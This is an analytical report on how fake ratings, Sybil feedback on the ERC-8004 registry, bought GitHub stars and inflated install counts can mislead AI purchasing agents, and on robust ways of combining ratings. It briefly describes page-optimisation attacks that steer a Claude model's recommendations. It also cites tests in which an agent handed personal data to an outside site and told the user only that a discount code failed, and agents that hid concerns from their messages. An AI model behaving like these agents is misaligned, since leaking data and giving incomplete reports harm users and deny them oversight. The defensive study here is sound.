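Even an agent that discounts ratings may still be easy to manipulate. Suppose two kettles cost $40 each, one with a genuine rating of 4.5 stars and the other with a rating raised to 4.6 by paid reviews. An agent that subtracts 0.3 from every rating compares 4.2 with 4.3 and still buys the second kettle.

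The same discount can help when prices differ. If the honest kettle costs $36, an agent that would pay $6 more for an extra tenth of a star still picks the manipulated one. If the agent halves the weight it gives to ratings, it will pay only $3 more and will pick the honest kettle. Discounting all ratings therefore limits how much extra a seller can charge for a product with a bought lead, but the agent will still pick that product when prices are equal.

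To do that, the agent has to discount the manipulated product's score more than the honest one's. This requires evidence that differs between the two products, such as the overlap in reviewers, which a platform can see and an agent usually can't. So the argument needs only a weaker third premise, that the agent does not discount manipulated scores more than honest ones. The experiments above don't contradict this premise, but none tests it directly.

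When mainly bad firms inflate their scores, as seems to happen on Amazon, correcting every score by the same amount can leave a worse product ranked first. This limits the objection, based on Dellarocas's model, that scores stay informative if every reader allows for inflation.

### What may be worse for agents than for people

Agents may also be more vulnerable than human shoppers to manipulation around fixed cut-offs. If a user tells an agent to consider only products with "4.5 stars or more", the agent may apply the rule literally where a person would make an exception for a promising product rated 4.4. If the site rounds averages to one decimal place, a product with 45 reviews and an average of exactly 4.4 needs only five fake five-star reviews to display 4.5. The agent would then consider that product but exclude a rival with an honest 4.4 without looking at its price or reviews.

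This is an inference from how such rules work. None of the experiments on agents described so far tested a fixed cut-off. People can also filter by star rating on shopping sites, so any difference between agents and people would be in how often they apply these filters and how rarely they look beyond the filtered results.

Agents that run on the same model may also all make the same mistake at once. Suppose a false rating has a 30% chance of fooling each of 1,000 people, independently of the others. It will almost certainly fool between 250 and 350 of them. If the buyers are instead 1,000 agents that run on one model and always make the same choice, there is a 30% chance that the rating fools all of them and a 70% chance that it fools none. The average is 300 in both cases, so shared errors alone don't raise the expected damage.

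AI agents make ratings a more attractive target if the attacker can find out in advance which attempts will work. A seller with access to the same model can show it copies of the category page with different scores and learn how large a lead its product needs to be chosen, before buying any reviews. Companies also test their pages on human shoppers, but those tests need real visitors, and one visitor's choice is a poor predictor of the next one's.

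*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for rehearsal, although it concerns the text of web pages rather than ratings. Automated trial and error on one web page moved a chosen business to the top of a Claude model's recommendations in 62 of 124 attempts, and the successful versions worked again in about 80% of fresh sessions.

The evidence for shared mistakes is less complete. In the hotel audit, the Claude models gave the same recommendation each time they received the same request, but nobody seems to have measured how often agents agree when a rating is false. Differences between models offer some protection. Chen and colleagues found that the most effective kind of attack varied by model family, so an attack tested on one model may fail on buyers who use another. Users' own instructions and purchase histories should also make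 agents' choices less uniform than in a laboratory.

Finally, perhaps no one will notice that something is wrong. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In a parallel experiment that participants did not know about, the company compared agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 with agents running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with the weaker agents got worse deals and did not notice. The agents were bargaining, not reading ratings, but a buyer who loses out because of a false rating is in a similar position, because the buyer sees the purchase and not the better product that the agent passed over.

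An agent's own account may not alert the user to a problem. The agent in Kankaala's test almost never told the user that it had given personal data to an outside website, and reported only that the discount code did not work. ScamWorld examined 220 runs in which a deceived agent had noted a specific concern and also written a message with its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but in none of its messages.

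Some buyers leave one-star reviews when they find that a product is bad, as many did after the Facebook campaigns ended. Delegating the purchase to an agent removes the human check before payment, but reviews still provide a check afterward as long as the person, or an agent that knows how the product performed, reports the result.

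## Ratings that AI agents use to choose other agents and tools

Buyers on a shopping site are usually human, and they notice when a product is bad. When one agent hires another to analyse data or check a contract, the buyer and the seller are both software, and the raters may be too. The two agents may belong to different companies and never deal with each other again.

A business can often avoid this problem by limiting whom its agents deal with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for an Australian government department, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organization governs all the agents. In the second, several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In the third, an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. An organization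 that runs all the agents has little need for ratings, and a shared platform can expel agents that cheat. In an open environment, an agent can rely on little except its own experience, what it can check for itself, and reports from strangers.

The protocols that connect agents do not cover whether the other party will do the work properly. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find and message one another, and Coinbase's x402 lets a program pay for a service when requesting it.

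### How ERC-8004 records an agent

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a public standard meant to fill the gap. The first draft came out in August 2025, and the registries went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger with identical copies on many computers. Anyone can add an entry for a fee, and nobody can delete one. People and programs use Ethereum through accounts called wallets, and anyone can create as many as they like without showing identification.

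The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file with its name, a description and the addresses where other programs can reach it. The number is a token that its owner can sell. Feedback is attached to the number, so whoever buys the token also gets the record, and a good score may describe work done under an earlier owner. An owner with a bad record can cheaply whitewash it by paying the fee to register again.

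An entry in the registry doesn't mean that a working agent exists. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues) counts 173,473 registrations on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to May 13, 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. Registrations have grown quickly since then. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October.

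The standard also describes a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having a second party repeat the job. Xiong and colleagues found no live version of it on the three blockchains. The third part, the reputation registry, was therefore the only one with any evidence of how agents behave.

### One feedback record

On February 6, 2026, a wallet rated agent 9382 on Ethereum. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page on a website for browsing the registry, shows a score of 100 under the tag "privacy", with "transparent" as a second tag. The attached comment reads: "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." The comment is about the standard and doesn't mention anything agent 9382 did. The attached file lists no task or payment.

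The page is also labeled "hash mismatch", which means that the hash on the ledger, a short fingerprint computed from a file, doesn't match the attached document. The mismatch is probably a technical error, because the reviewer embedded the document in the record itself, where nobody can alter it. But a program that reads only the number gets a perfect privacy score without the warning.

Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* lists the fields of a feedback record, including the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet, a value, the position of its decimal point, two free-form tags, and an optional link to a longer file. The registry takes the reviewer's address from the transaction, so nobody can post as another wallet without its key. Only the reviewer's wallet can withdraw the feedback, and the withdrawn record stays visible.

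The rules on who may submit feedback under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* have changed. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task authorized the client to rate it. A later draft required the rated agent's signature. An agent could presumably have refused to sign for a client who seemed likely to complain, and a dishonest owner could have signed for any number of their own wallets. The designers acknowledged in that draft that requiring permission only partly limits spam and that Sybil attacks remain possible.

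The live version has no such requirement. Anyone can rate an agent from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and authorized operators. Clients no longer need permission to leave a bad rating, but people who have never dealt with the agent can now rate it too. The ban on self-rating covers only registered addresses, so owners can still rate their own agents from other wallets.

### Four conditions on three blockchains

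Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average score must meet before another agent can rely on it. The ratings must share one scale, a few false ratings must not move the average far, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than the manipulator gains. They found that the registry met none of these conditions.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
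| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose only feedback came from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The ratings lack a common scale because the value field can hold any kind of number. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces the standard's examples, which include a quality rating of 87 out of 100, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560. Averaging that quality rating with that response time gives 323.5, and a slower agent would get a higher average. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures.

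A program can average only the ratings with one tag, but reviewers use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, 19 records with the tag "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100. Some reviewers apparently scored out of five and others out of 100, so a 4 could be a very good score or a very bad one.

The average is also easy to distort with false ratings, because the registry accepts values of up to 10^38 in either direction and one extreme value can outweigh all the honest ones. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, which a single rating of about −155,000 would bring to zero. Quicknode's website prevents this by ignoring values outside 0 to 100. But most agents have so few ratings that a few false ratings of 100 can still raise their average considerably. Among ratings that appear to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one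 more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed at most five.

Hardly any records cite a payment or a task as evidence of a real interaction, but the file that would hold this evidence is optional, and an honest client may leave it out. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made a payment, to anyone, of the type that x402 uses. About 94% had not. Some of them may have used free services or paid in another way, so this doesn't prove that they invented their ratings, but it does mean that a reader usually can't confirm that the reviewer was a customer.

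Raising the median agent's score to 90 on Base takes one forged record, which costs $0.0027, so the forgery pays for itself if it brings in a third of a cent. Agents on Base with payments that the team could trace had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the record. This comparison is rough because the $0.70 is past revenue, not the extra profit from a better score, and it excludes agents without traceable payments.

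The same figures suggest there isn't much to steal yet. If a typical paid agent has earned 70 cents, it is not obvious why anyone would inflate its score. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether manipulated scores had led any agent to choose a worse partner or lose money.

### Wallets with the same first funder

A new wallet is empty, so it can't pay the fee for posting feedback until someone sends it coins. The ledger shows who sent the first coins. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, even if the reviewers were active on different blockchains.

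This test can flag innocent people. Suppose 500 strangers buy coins on the same exchange and withdraw them to new wallets. If the exchange pays all withdrawals from one account, the 500 wallets share a first funder. A company that opens wallets for its customers and pays their first fees would create the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but they do not mention excluding exchanges.

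Reviewers on Base may have paid for sham jobs in order to leave ratings. Of the 669 records there that cite an x402 payment by its number, 668 point to real payments into the shared escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. But flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records on Base with a payment proof, the same share as among records with no evidence. The published figures are equally consistent with these reviewers being real customers of the marketplace who received their first coins from a common source.

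Other patterns are hard to explain as the activity of unrelated customers of an exchange. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. On BSC, 20 wallets with a single funder wrote 21,863 feedback records, about three-quarters of the total on that blockchain.

Coordinated feedback isn't always dishonest. SATI's guide encourages monitoring companies to test agents regularly and publish whether they respond. A company that did this from 20 wallets would fail the first-funder test even if every report were accurate. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9.1 points on BSC. Owners promoting their own agents would explain the increase but not the decrease. On Ethereum,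 the increase was 15.9 points for agents that declared a service, which are the ones other agents are most likely to hire.

The share of coordinated reviewers is therefore the least certain of the study's main findings, but the four conditions don't depend on it. Even if every flagged reviewer were honest and independent, the ratings would still lack a common scale and evidence of real dealings, and one more record could still change most scores.

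### Choosing which reviewers to count

The designers of ERC-8004 never recommended the raw average. They warned in their draft, "Without filtering by clientAddresses, results are subject to Sybil/spam attacks." The client addresses are the reviewers' wallets. Matos reports in *Ethereum aims to stop rogue AI agents from stealing trust* that, in the version that went live, a program must supply a list of reviewers before the registry will calculate an average. Part of the criticism by Xiong and colleagues therefore concerns a use the designers had already warned against.

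But the list doesn't have to be selective. The registry also provides the addresses of everyone who has rated an agent, and a program can submit that whole list to get the unfiltered average. A more careful programmer has to work out which reviewers to trust, which is the same kind of problem as working out which agents to trust. The designers expected other people to build reputation systems for reviewers, but according to Xiong and colleagues, these don't exist yet.

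Some websites apply their own filters. Quicknode considers how many different wallets have rated an agent and penalizes feedback from wallets with little history. This makes Sybil attacks more expensive, but it also discounts feedback from honest newcomers, much like the dues that Friedman and Resnick described. Matos points out that whoever runs the best filters could become a new gatekeeper, although Ethereum promoted the standard as a way to do without gatekeepers.

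An agent's score can also depend on the blockchain where it is rated. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, and their scores on the two were uncorrelated. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

An agent could instead start from parties it already trusts and follow their links to others, the approach Zhang and colleagues use to limit payments to strangers. The registry's feedback contains few such links so far. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis, reports that agents rarely rate one another and that the feedback network is sparse.

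### Bought stars on GitHub

Agents that write software also have to choose which existing programs to build on. Many of these programs are on GitHub, the main website for open-source development, where each project has a page called a repository. Users can star a repository to show appreciation or to bookmark it. There are no negative stars, so the star count measures attention more than quality. Developers rely on the count when they choose software, even though earlier research found only a moderate correlation between stars and use.

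Sellers offer GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for two signs of this trade. Some accounts star a single repository and then do almost nothing else. Others repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time, because the seller has promised delivery by a certain date. To find the second pattern, the team looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which every repository got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

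In data from July 2019 to December 2024, the team found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Some went to popular projects that probably hadn't bought any, since fake accounts also star well-known repositories to look normal. The team therefore kept only repositories that, in at least one month, received more than 50 suspected fake stars that made up more than half of that month's new stars. Suspected fakes also had to make up more than a tenth of the repository's total stars. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

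The method found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, about 90% of the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. GitHub may have removed many of them for malware or piracy, so their disappearance doesn't prove that they bought stars. Hao He and colleagues say their evidence isn't enough to justify punishing anyone. Even if the method were 99% precise, it would wrongly flag about 180 repositories.

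Suspected fake stars made up about 1% or less of all stars in any month, but they were concentrated in small, new projects. In July 2024, the worst month, about 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign, so about one in six entries on an agent's shortlist of such repositories would have been suspect.

Most of the vanished repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the team infers that many of them contained malware. One that the team examined had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake. It looked like a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. Among the surviving repositories that the team classified, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing.

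Bought stars seem to have worked poorly on human developers. They attracted extra attention for less than two months and then became a liability. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories reached GitHub's trending page. Another 229 were linked to packages in the public directories from which developers install software, and 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them.

It isn't clear whether coding agents would be as hard to fool, because the shopping experiments tested ratings and review counts, not repository stars. A careful agent could find better evidence, since accounts in these campaigns rarely reported bugs or contributed code, and 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days. The page of the repository with 111 stars even included a user's warning about the hidden malware. But the agents in ScamWorld seldom looked at other pages before going ahead, and an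 agent with the same habit would have missed that warning.

### Directories of skills and tool servers

Agents can also add to their abilities with skills and tool servers. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A tool server is a program that offers functions to agents, often through MCP. Public directories list thousands of them and show how popular each one is to help users choose. One directory, skills.sh, displays a skill's number of installations and GitHub stars. Its entry *ERC-8004* covers how to query agents' reputations. An agent might therefore choose a skill by its install count, then rely on that skill to check other agents' reputations.

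An install count is weaker evidence than a rating because it includes people and programs that tried the skill and found it useless. If a directory counts every download, an agent that reinstalls the same skill for each job raises the total each time. Inflating the count may cost almost nothing, because attackers don't have to buy a product first the way Amazon's fake reviewers did.

Install counts could also reinforce themselves. If a thousand agents run on the same model, and that model chooses the most-installed skill, they would add a thousand installs to that skill's lead without comparing it with the alternatives. An attacker would only need to get a skill to the top once, and honest agents would then keep it there.

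The possible losses are also larger than in shopping. Someone whose agent buys a bad $40 kettle loses at most $40, but a malicious skill or tool server may be able to use any files, accounts and payment methods the agent can reach. Many of these tools are free, so their price doesn't indicate how much damage they could do. This makes it especially hard to meet Xiong and colleagues' fourth condition, that manipulation must cost more than it gains.

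## Robust ways of combining ratings

An operator can make manipulation harder by changing how it calculates scores from ratings. Robust aggregation means combining ratings so that a limited share of false ones has a limited effect. Some methods need only the ratings, while others also require data on who gave each one.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

The breakdown point of a scoring rule is the smallest share of false inputs that can move the combined score arbitrarily far. Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009) apply this measure to ratings in *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one false value can move it any distance if the value is large enough. The ERC-8004 registry accepts such large values, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that a single record can move a score in that registry.

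The median is the middle value when the ratings are sorted. Its breakdown point is one half, the highest possible, because once most ratings are false, the numbers alone can't show which ones are honest. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the ratings from each end and averages the rest. If it drops 10% from each end, its breakdown point is 10%.

On a five-star scale, no single rating can be very large, so the breakdown point can mislead. Suppose a product has 40 honest ratings: 22 fives, 10 fours, 4 threes, 2 twos and 2 ones. The table shows how each score changes if an attacker adds either 24 false five-star ratings or 4 false one-star ratings. When there are two middle ratings, the median is the lower one, as in Garcin and colleagues' work.

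| Rule | Breakdown point | Honest ratings only | With 24 false fives | With 4 false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 4.20 | 4.50 | 3.91 |
| Trimmed mean (10% off each end) | 10% | 4.44 | 4.73 | 4.11 |
| Median | 50% | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Trimming gives almost no protection in this example. The false fives raise the mean by 0.30 and the trimmed mean by 0.29. Trimming removes extreme values, but a false five isn't extreme when most honest buyers also give five stars. At the low end, trimming mostly removes honest complaints, so the trimmed mean is higher than the mean even before the attack.

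The median does not change after the 24 false five-star ratings, but it drops a whole star after four false one-star ratings, because those four are just enough to reduce the fives to half of all ratings. It also hides real differences, since a product with 55% five-star ratings and one with 80% both have a median of 5. If ratings were as inflated as in the market Filippas and colleagues studied, where 85% of contracts ended with a perfect score, nearly everyone would have the same median.

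Garcin and colleagues tested these rules on hotel reviews they collected from a travel website in 2007. They took up to 100 hotels in each of four cities and added false five-star ratings to a hotel until its rank changed. Depending on the city, this took an average of 2 to 8 false ratings under the mean and 4 to 41 under the median. A mean that gave recent reviews more weight was the easiest to manipulate, requiring about 2 false ratings.

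Part of the median's advantage may come from how the team broke ties. Only five medians were possible, so many hotels tied, and the team ranked those by their number of reviews, which an attacker can also inflate. Under this rule, even a false complaint would help a hotel as long as its median stayed the same.

In *Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2009) compared the median with the mean in a film recommender that predicts a user's ratings from those of similar users. They added 144 fake users to 943 real ones to promote a chosen film. The film appeared in short lists of recommendations much less often with the median than with the mean. However, the median's predictions were off by 0.63 stars on average, compared with 0.58 for the mean. When the recommender compared films instead of users, the median gave no noticeable extra protection.

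The median also gives sincere raters less reason to exaggerate. A buyer who thinks a product with a mean rating of 4.6 deserves four stars can lower the mean more by giving it one star than by giving it four. If the median is 5, either rating has the same effect on it, because both are below it.

### How many false ratings an attack takes

For the mean, a little algebra gives the price of an attack. Suppose a product has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker adds *k* ratings at the maximum *v*. The new mean is (*nm* + *kv*) / (*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to the target *t* and solving for *k* gives

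*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*).

To raise a product's mean rating from 4.2 to 4.5, an attacker needs 40 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 24 false ratings of 5 if the product has 40 ratings, and 2,400 if it has 4,000. In both cases, the false ratings make up 37.5% of the new total.

The number of false ratings an attacker needs also rises steeply near the top of the scale. Raising the average of the product with 40 ratings to 4.9 takes 280 false fives, because each one is only 0.1 above the target.

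The same formula works for attacks on a rival, with *v* as the lowest rating. Garcin and colleagues calculate that 17 one-star ratings would lower a hotel with 100 ratings from 4.5 to 4. The hotel would then need 119 five-star ratings to get back to 4.5. Recovery takes more ratings because a five is only half a star above the old average, while a one is 3.5 stars below it. So where anyone can post without buying, an attacker needs far fewer ratings to lower a rival's high score than the rival needs to restore it.

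An operator that finds the median too coarse might publish the share of five-star ratings instead. That share is a mean of ones and zeros, so the formula also applies to it. Adding 50 false five-star ratings to 40 genuine ratings raises the share from 55% to 80%.

### Shrinkage towards a prior

A product whose only rating is a five has a mean of 5.0, which puts it above almost every established product. Shrinkage corrects this by mixing the product's ratings with a prior, which is an estimate of what a typical product would score. If the prior is *p* and counts as much as *w* ratings, the score is

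(*wp* + *nm*) / (*w* + *n*).

Suppose the prior is 3.8 stars and counts as 20 ratings. Five five-star ratings then give a score of (76 + 25) / 25 = 4.04, and fifty give (76 + 250) / 70 = 4.66. A new seller can still buy a high score, but reaching 4.5 now takes 28 fake five-star ratings instead of one.

With the prior, an attacker aiming for a score of 4.5 needs 28 more false five-star ratings, however many ratings the product already has. The total rises from 24 to 52 for the product with 40 ratings, and from 2,400 to 2,428 for the product with 4,000. Shrinkage therefore raises the cost of an attack mainly for products with few ratings, and it does not stop an attacker who is willing to buy the extra ratings.

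It also holds back honest newcomers more than it does cheats. A new product whose buyers give it 4.6 on average needs 140 ratings before its score reaches 4.5, five times as many as a seller who buys only five-star ratings needs. These are dues of the kind that Friedman and Resnick described, except that they are lower for cheats.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derive a similar rule from probability theory. They use a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Before any feedback arrives, the curve is flat, so every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, the expected success rate is

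(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Shrinkage towards 50%, with a prior worth two ratings, adds one positive and one negative report to every seller's record. A seller with seven positive reports and one negative one then scores 80% instead of 87.5%. Such a weak prior does little against an attacker, since eight fake positive reports take a seller with no other reports to 90%.

Jøsang and Ismail also let the operator give more weight to feedback on expensive sales. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good feedback, which they had built up by praising each other and by making honest sales first. If those honest sales were cheap, weighting by value would have made them count for less in the score.

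Another option is to multiply the weight of old reports by a fixed factor below 1 each time a new report arrives. This helps readers notice when a good seller turns bad, but it also lets attackers shift a rating with fewer fake reports. With a factor of 0.9, the ten latest reports carry about 65% of the weight, even if thousands came before them. In the hotel test, the mean that favoured recent reviews was the easiest to manipulate.

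The system can also discount a report according to the rater's own reputation. Under its formula, a good report from someone with eight good marks and no bad ones counts as 0.73 of a report, and one from someone with no marks counts as zero. But a good record as a seller does not guarantee honest ratings, since someone who always ships on time may still lie about a friend's goods.

Shrinkage also works less well when it counts correlated ratings as independent. Suppose 1,000 ratings from agents running on the same model average 4.8 stars but carry only as much information as ten independent ones. With the prior of 3.8 worth 20 ratings, counting all 1,000 gives a score of 4.78, while counting them as ten gives 4.13.

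### Influence that raters have to earn

An operator can also check whether a rater's earlier ratings proved useful. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami summarize the influence limiter, an algorithm of this kind that they published in 2007. It works with a recommender that predicts how much a user will like an item and updates the prediction as other people's ratings arrive. After the user rates the item, the algorithm calculates how far each earlier rating moved the prediction towards or away from the user's rating.

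Suppose the prediction for a film is 3 stars, Eva's rating moves it to 4, and the user then gives the film 5. Eva has reduced the error from 2 stars to 1, so she earns one star of credit. If she had made the prediction worse, she would have lost credit. The algorithm scales down each new rating so that it can do no more harm than the rater's credit plus a small allowance, *c* / *n*, where *n* is the number of false identities the operator wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage the operator will accept. If *c* is 1 star and *n* is 100, each new identity can add at most 0.01 stars of error, and 100 identities can add at most 1 star in total across all items.

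This limit applies to net damage. A rater can gain credit by rating a hundred kettles accurately and use it to lie once about a car seat. The user's predictions are no worse overall, but the lie may matter more to the user than all the accurate kettle ratings. The algorithm also accounts for only a rating's immediate effect, and Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker could submit ratings designed to distort later predictions.

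Honest newcomers have little influence at first, so the recommender loses some of the information they provide. Resnick and Sami proved that this loss is at most proportional to the logarithm of *n* / *c* for each honest rater, and that any algorithm with the same protection must lose about that much in the worst case.

A recommender has to wait before trusting a rater because some random guessers get lucky. If a million identities guess whether a user will like each of ten films, about 1,000 of them will be right every time. It takes about 20 films to reduce the number of perfect records to one. Doubling the number of identities adds one film to the wait, so a recommender can protect against many false identities without waiting much longer. It can't protect against an unlimited number, because it would have to ignore honest raters forever.

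*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a related protocol for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, and the worst-case loss to each honest user doesn't depend on how many users there are. The guarantee covers every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share the system.

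### A fixed limit for each rater

The influence limiter needs a long history for each rater. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) instead gives every rater the same fixed limit on influence. It is designed for large sites, where most items have few honest ratings and some have none. The median fails there because a single false rating of 5 gives a product with no honest ratings a median of 5.

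They require that removing any one rater never changes an item's score by more than a chosen amount *L*. A group of *F* dishonest raters can then move a score by at most *F* × *L*. Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement, so the team designed a median that is tied to a default score, as if by a spring. Every rating pulls the score towards itself with the same force, no matter how far away it is. The default pulls back harder as the score moves away from it. Unless the score comes to rest exactly on one of the ratings, it settles at

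default + *L* × (number of ratings above the score − number below it).

Suppose the default score is 3.8 stars and the limit *L* is 0.05. One false five-star rating raises an unrated product's score to 3.85, and 14 raise it to 4.5. Lowering *L* to 0.01 increases the number needed to 70, but a good new product then also needs 70 honest five-star ratings to reach 4.5. The limit matters most for products with few ratings. If a product has 4,000 ratings, one more moves the ordinary mean by at most 0.001 stars, far below either limit.

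The team's full algorithm, Mehestan, also handles raters who use the scale differently, such as a harsh one who gives decent products three stars and a generous one who gives them five. It compares raters who have scored the same items, stretches and shifts each rater's scores to fit a common scale, and then combines the scores with the limited median.

If all raters share the same underlying preferences, Mehestan is guaranteed to recover them once each item has enough ratings. A stricter limit requires more ratings. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and an *L* of 0.1, the formula gives 1,280 raters per item.

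Mehestan worked with far fewer raters in simulations, which used 150 honest raters and 300 items. A limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and improved it when some raters were malicious. When ratings were very sparse, however, a simpler median did better, because too few raters had items in common. Ratings on shopping sites may often be that sparse, since Garcin and colleagues note that most people on typical review sites submit only one review.

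### When most ratings are false

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study what can still be learned when honest data are in the minority. Suppose half of a product's raters give it about 3 stars, the other half give it about 4.5, and one of the two groups is lying. Any single estimate could be wrong because the ratings alone don't show which group is lying, but a list containing both 3 and 4.5 is sure to include a good estimate.

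They proved a general version of this for many kinds of estimates, including means. If a share *α* of the data is honest, an algorithm can produce a list of about 1/*α* answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. For example, if 20% of the data is honest, the list has about five answers. The proof assumes nothing about the false data. False data can't shift the answer much if it resembles the honest data. If it looks very different, it forms separate groups, and in this example there is room for only about five groups as large as the honest one.

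Choosing a single answer from the list then requires a few trusted data points, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A marketplace could get trusted data by making test purchases. Jøsang and Ismail mention a Consumer Reports service that rated merchants this way.

The theorem's bound on the error is a multiple of how much the honest data vary, and it grows as the honest share shrinks. Honest ratings of one product may easily vary by a star on a scale that is only four stars wide, so the theorem is little help with a single product's average. It is more useful when each rater has scored many products, because liars then have a whole pattern of ratings to imitate.

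*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) uses patterns in ratings to find reliable raters, even when most raters are unreliable. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so their ratings form one large group. If 200 of 1,000 raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The operator rates some items itself and picks the group whose ratings best match its own. Without the operator's ratings, nobody could tell the honest raters from a group of liars who copied their pattern with the items shuffled.

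The number of items the operator has to rate does not grow with the number of raters. Suppose the operator wants to find the best 10% of items and will accept an average quality loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the formula gives about 1,000 items for the operator to rate. But if half the raters are reliable, each rater has to provide about 800,000 ratings by the same formula. The team says this second number can probably be reduced.

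Two of the proof's assumptions also fit shopping poorly. The proof assumes that the operator assigns items to raters at random, but shoppers choose what they buy. It also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, but agents running on the same model may make the same ones.

### What an agent has to see

An agent that receives only an average rating can't apply any of these methods. It can't recover the median from an average of 4.5, or tell whether 40 or 4,000 people gave ratings. The table shows which methods the agent can use as it receives more of the rating data.

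| What the agent sees | What it can calculate |
|---|---|
| The average | None of the scores above |
| The average and the number of ratings | A shrunken average, if it has a prior |
| The number of ratings at each star level | The median and the trimmed mean |
| The date and sale price behind each rating | A score that favours recent or expensive sales |
| Each rater's ratings across many products | Robust sparse voting, and groups of raters who agree |
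| The same, plus some ratings it can trust | Which group of raters to believe |
| The order in which ratings arrived, who gave them, and the user's own later verdicts | The influence limiter |

Many product pages show the number of ratings, so shrinkage is the method an agent can most often use. Shrinkage still needs a prior, and the obvious choice is the average rating for the product's category, but fake reviews may have inflated that average too.

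An agent that recorded a product's rating count and average on an earlier visit can calculate the average of the ratings added since. If a product had 40 ratings averaging 4.2 last month and has 64 averaging 4.5 now, the 24 new ratings average (64 × 4.5 − 40 × 4.2) / 24 = 5.0. Rounding in the displayed averages could change this figure by about 0.2. The calculation assumes that the site shows a plain mean and deleted no ratings between visits.

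A platform has nearly all the information in the table, but it has to collect trusted ratings. Anyone who reads a public registry such as ERC-8004 has the same information, although many of the registry's wallets may belong to one attacker.

### When identities are free

None of these methods works if false identities are unlimited and free. If each rater's effect on a score is limited to *L*, *F* false identities can still move the score by *F* × *L*, and the attacker can make *F* as large as they want. An attacker can control the median once false ratings outnumber honest ones. In the approach of Charikar and colleagues, every extra false identity reduces the honest share, which lengthens the list of possible answers and weakens the guarantee. Changing the formula can't remove the problem entirely, because Cheng and Friedman's theorem covers every nontrivial rule that ignores names.

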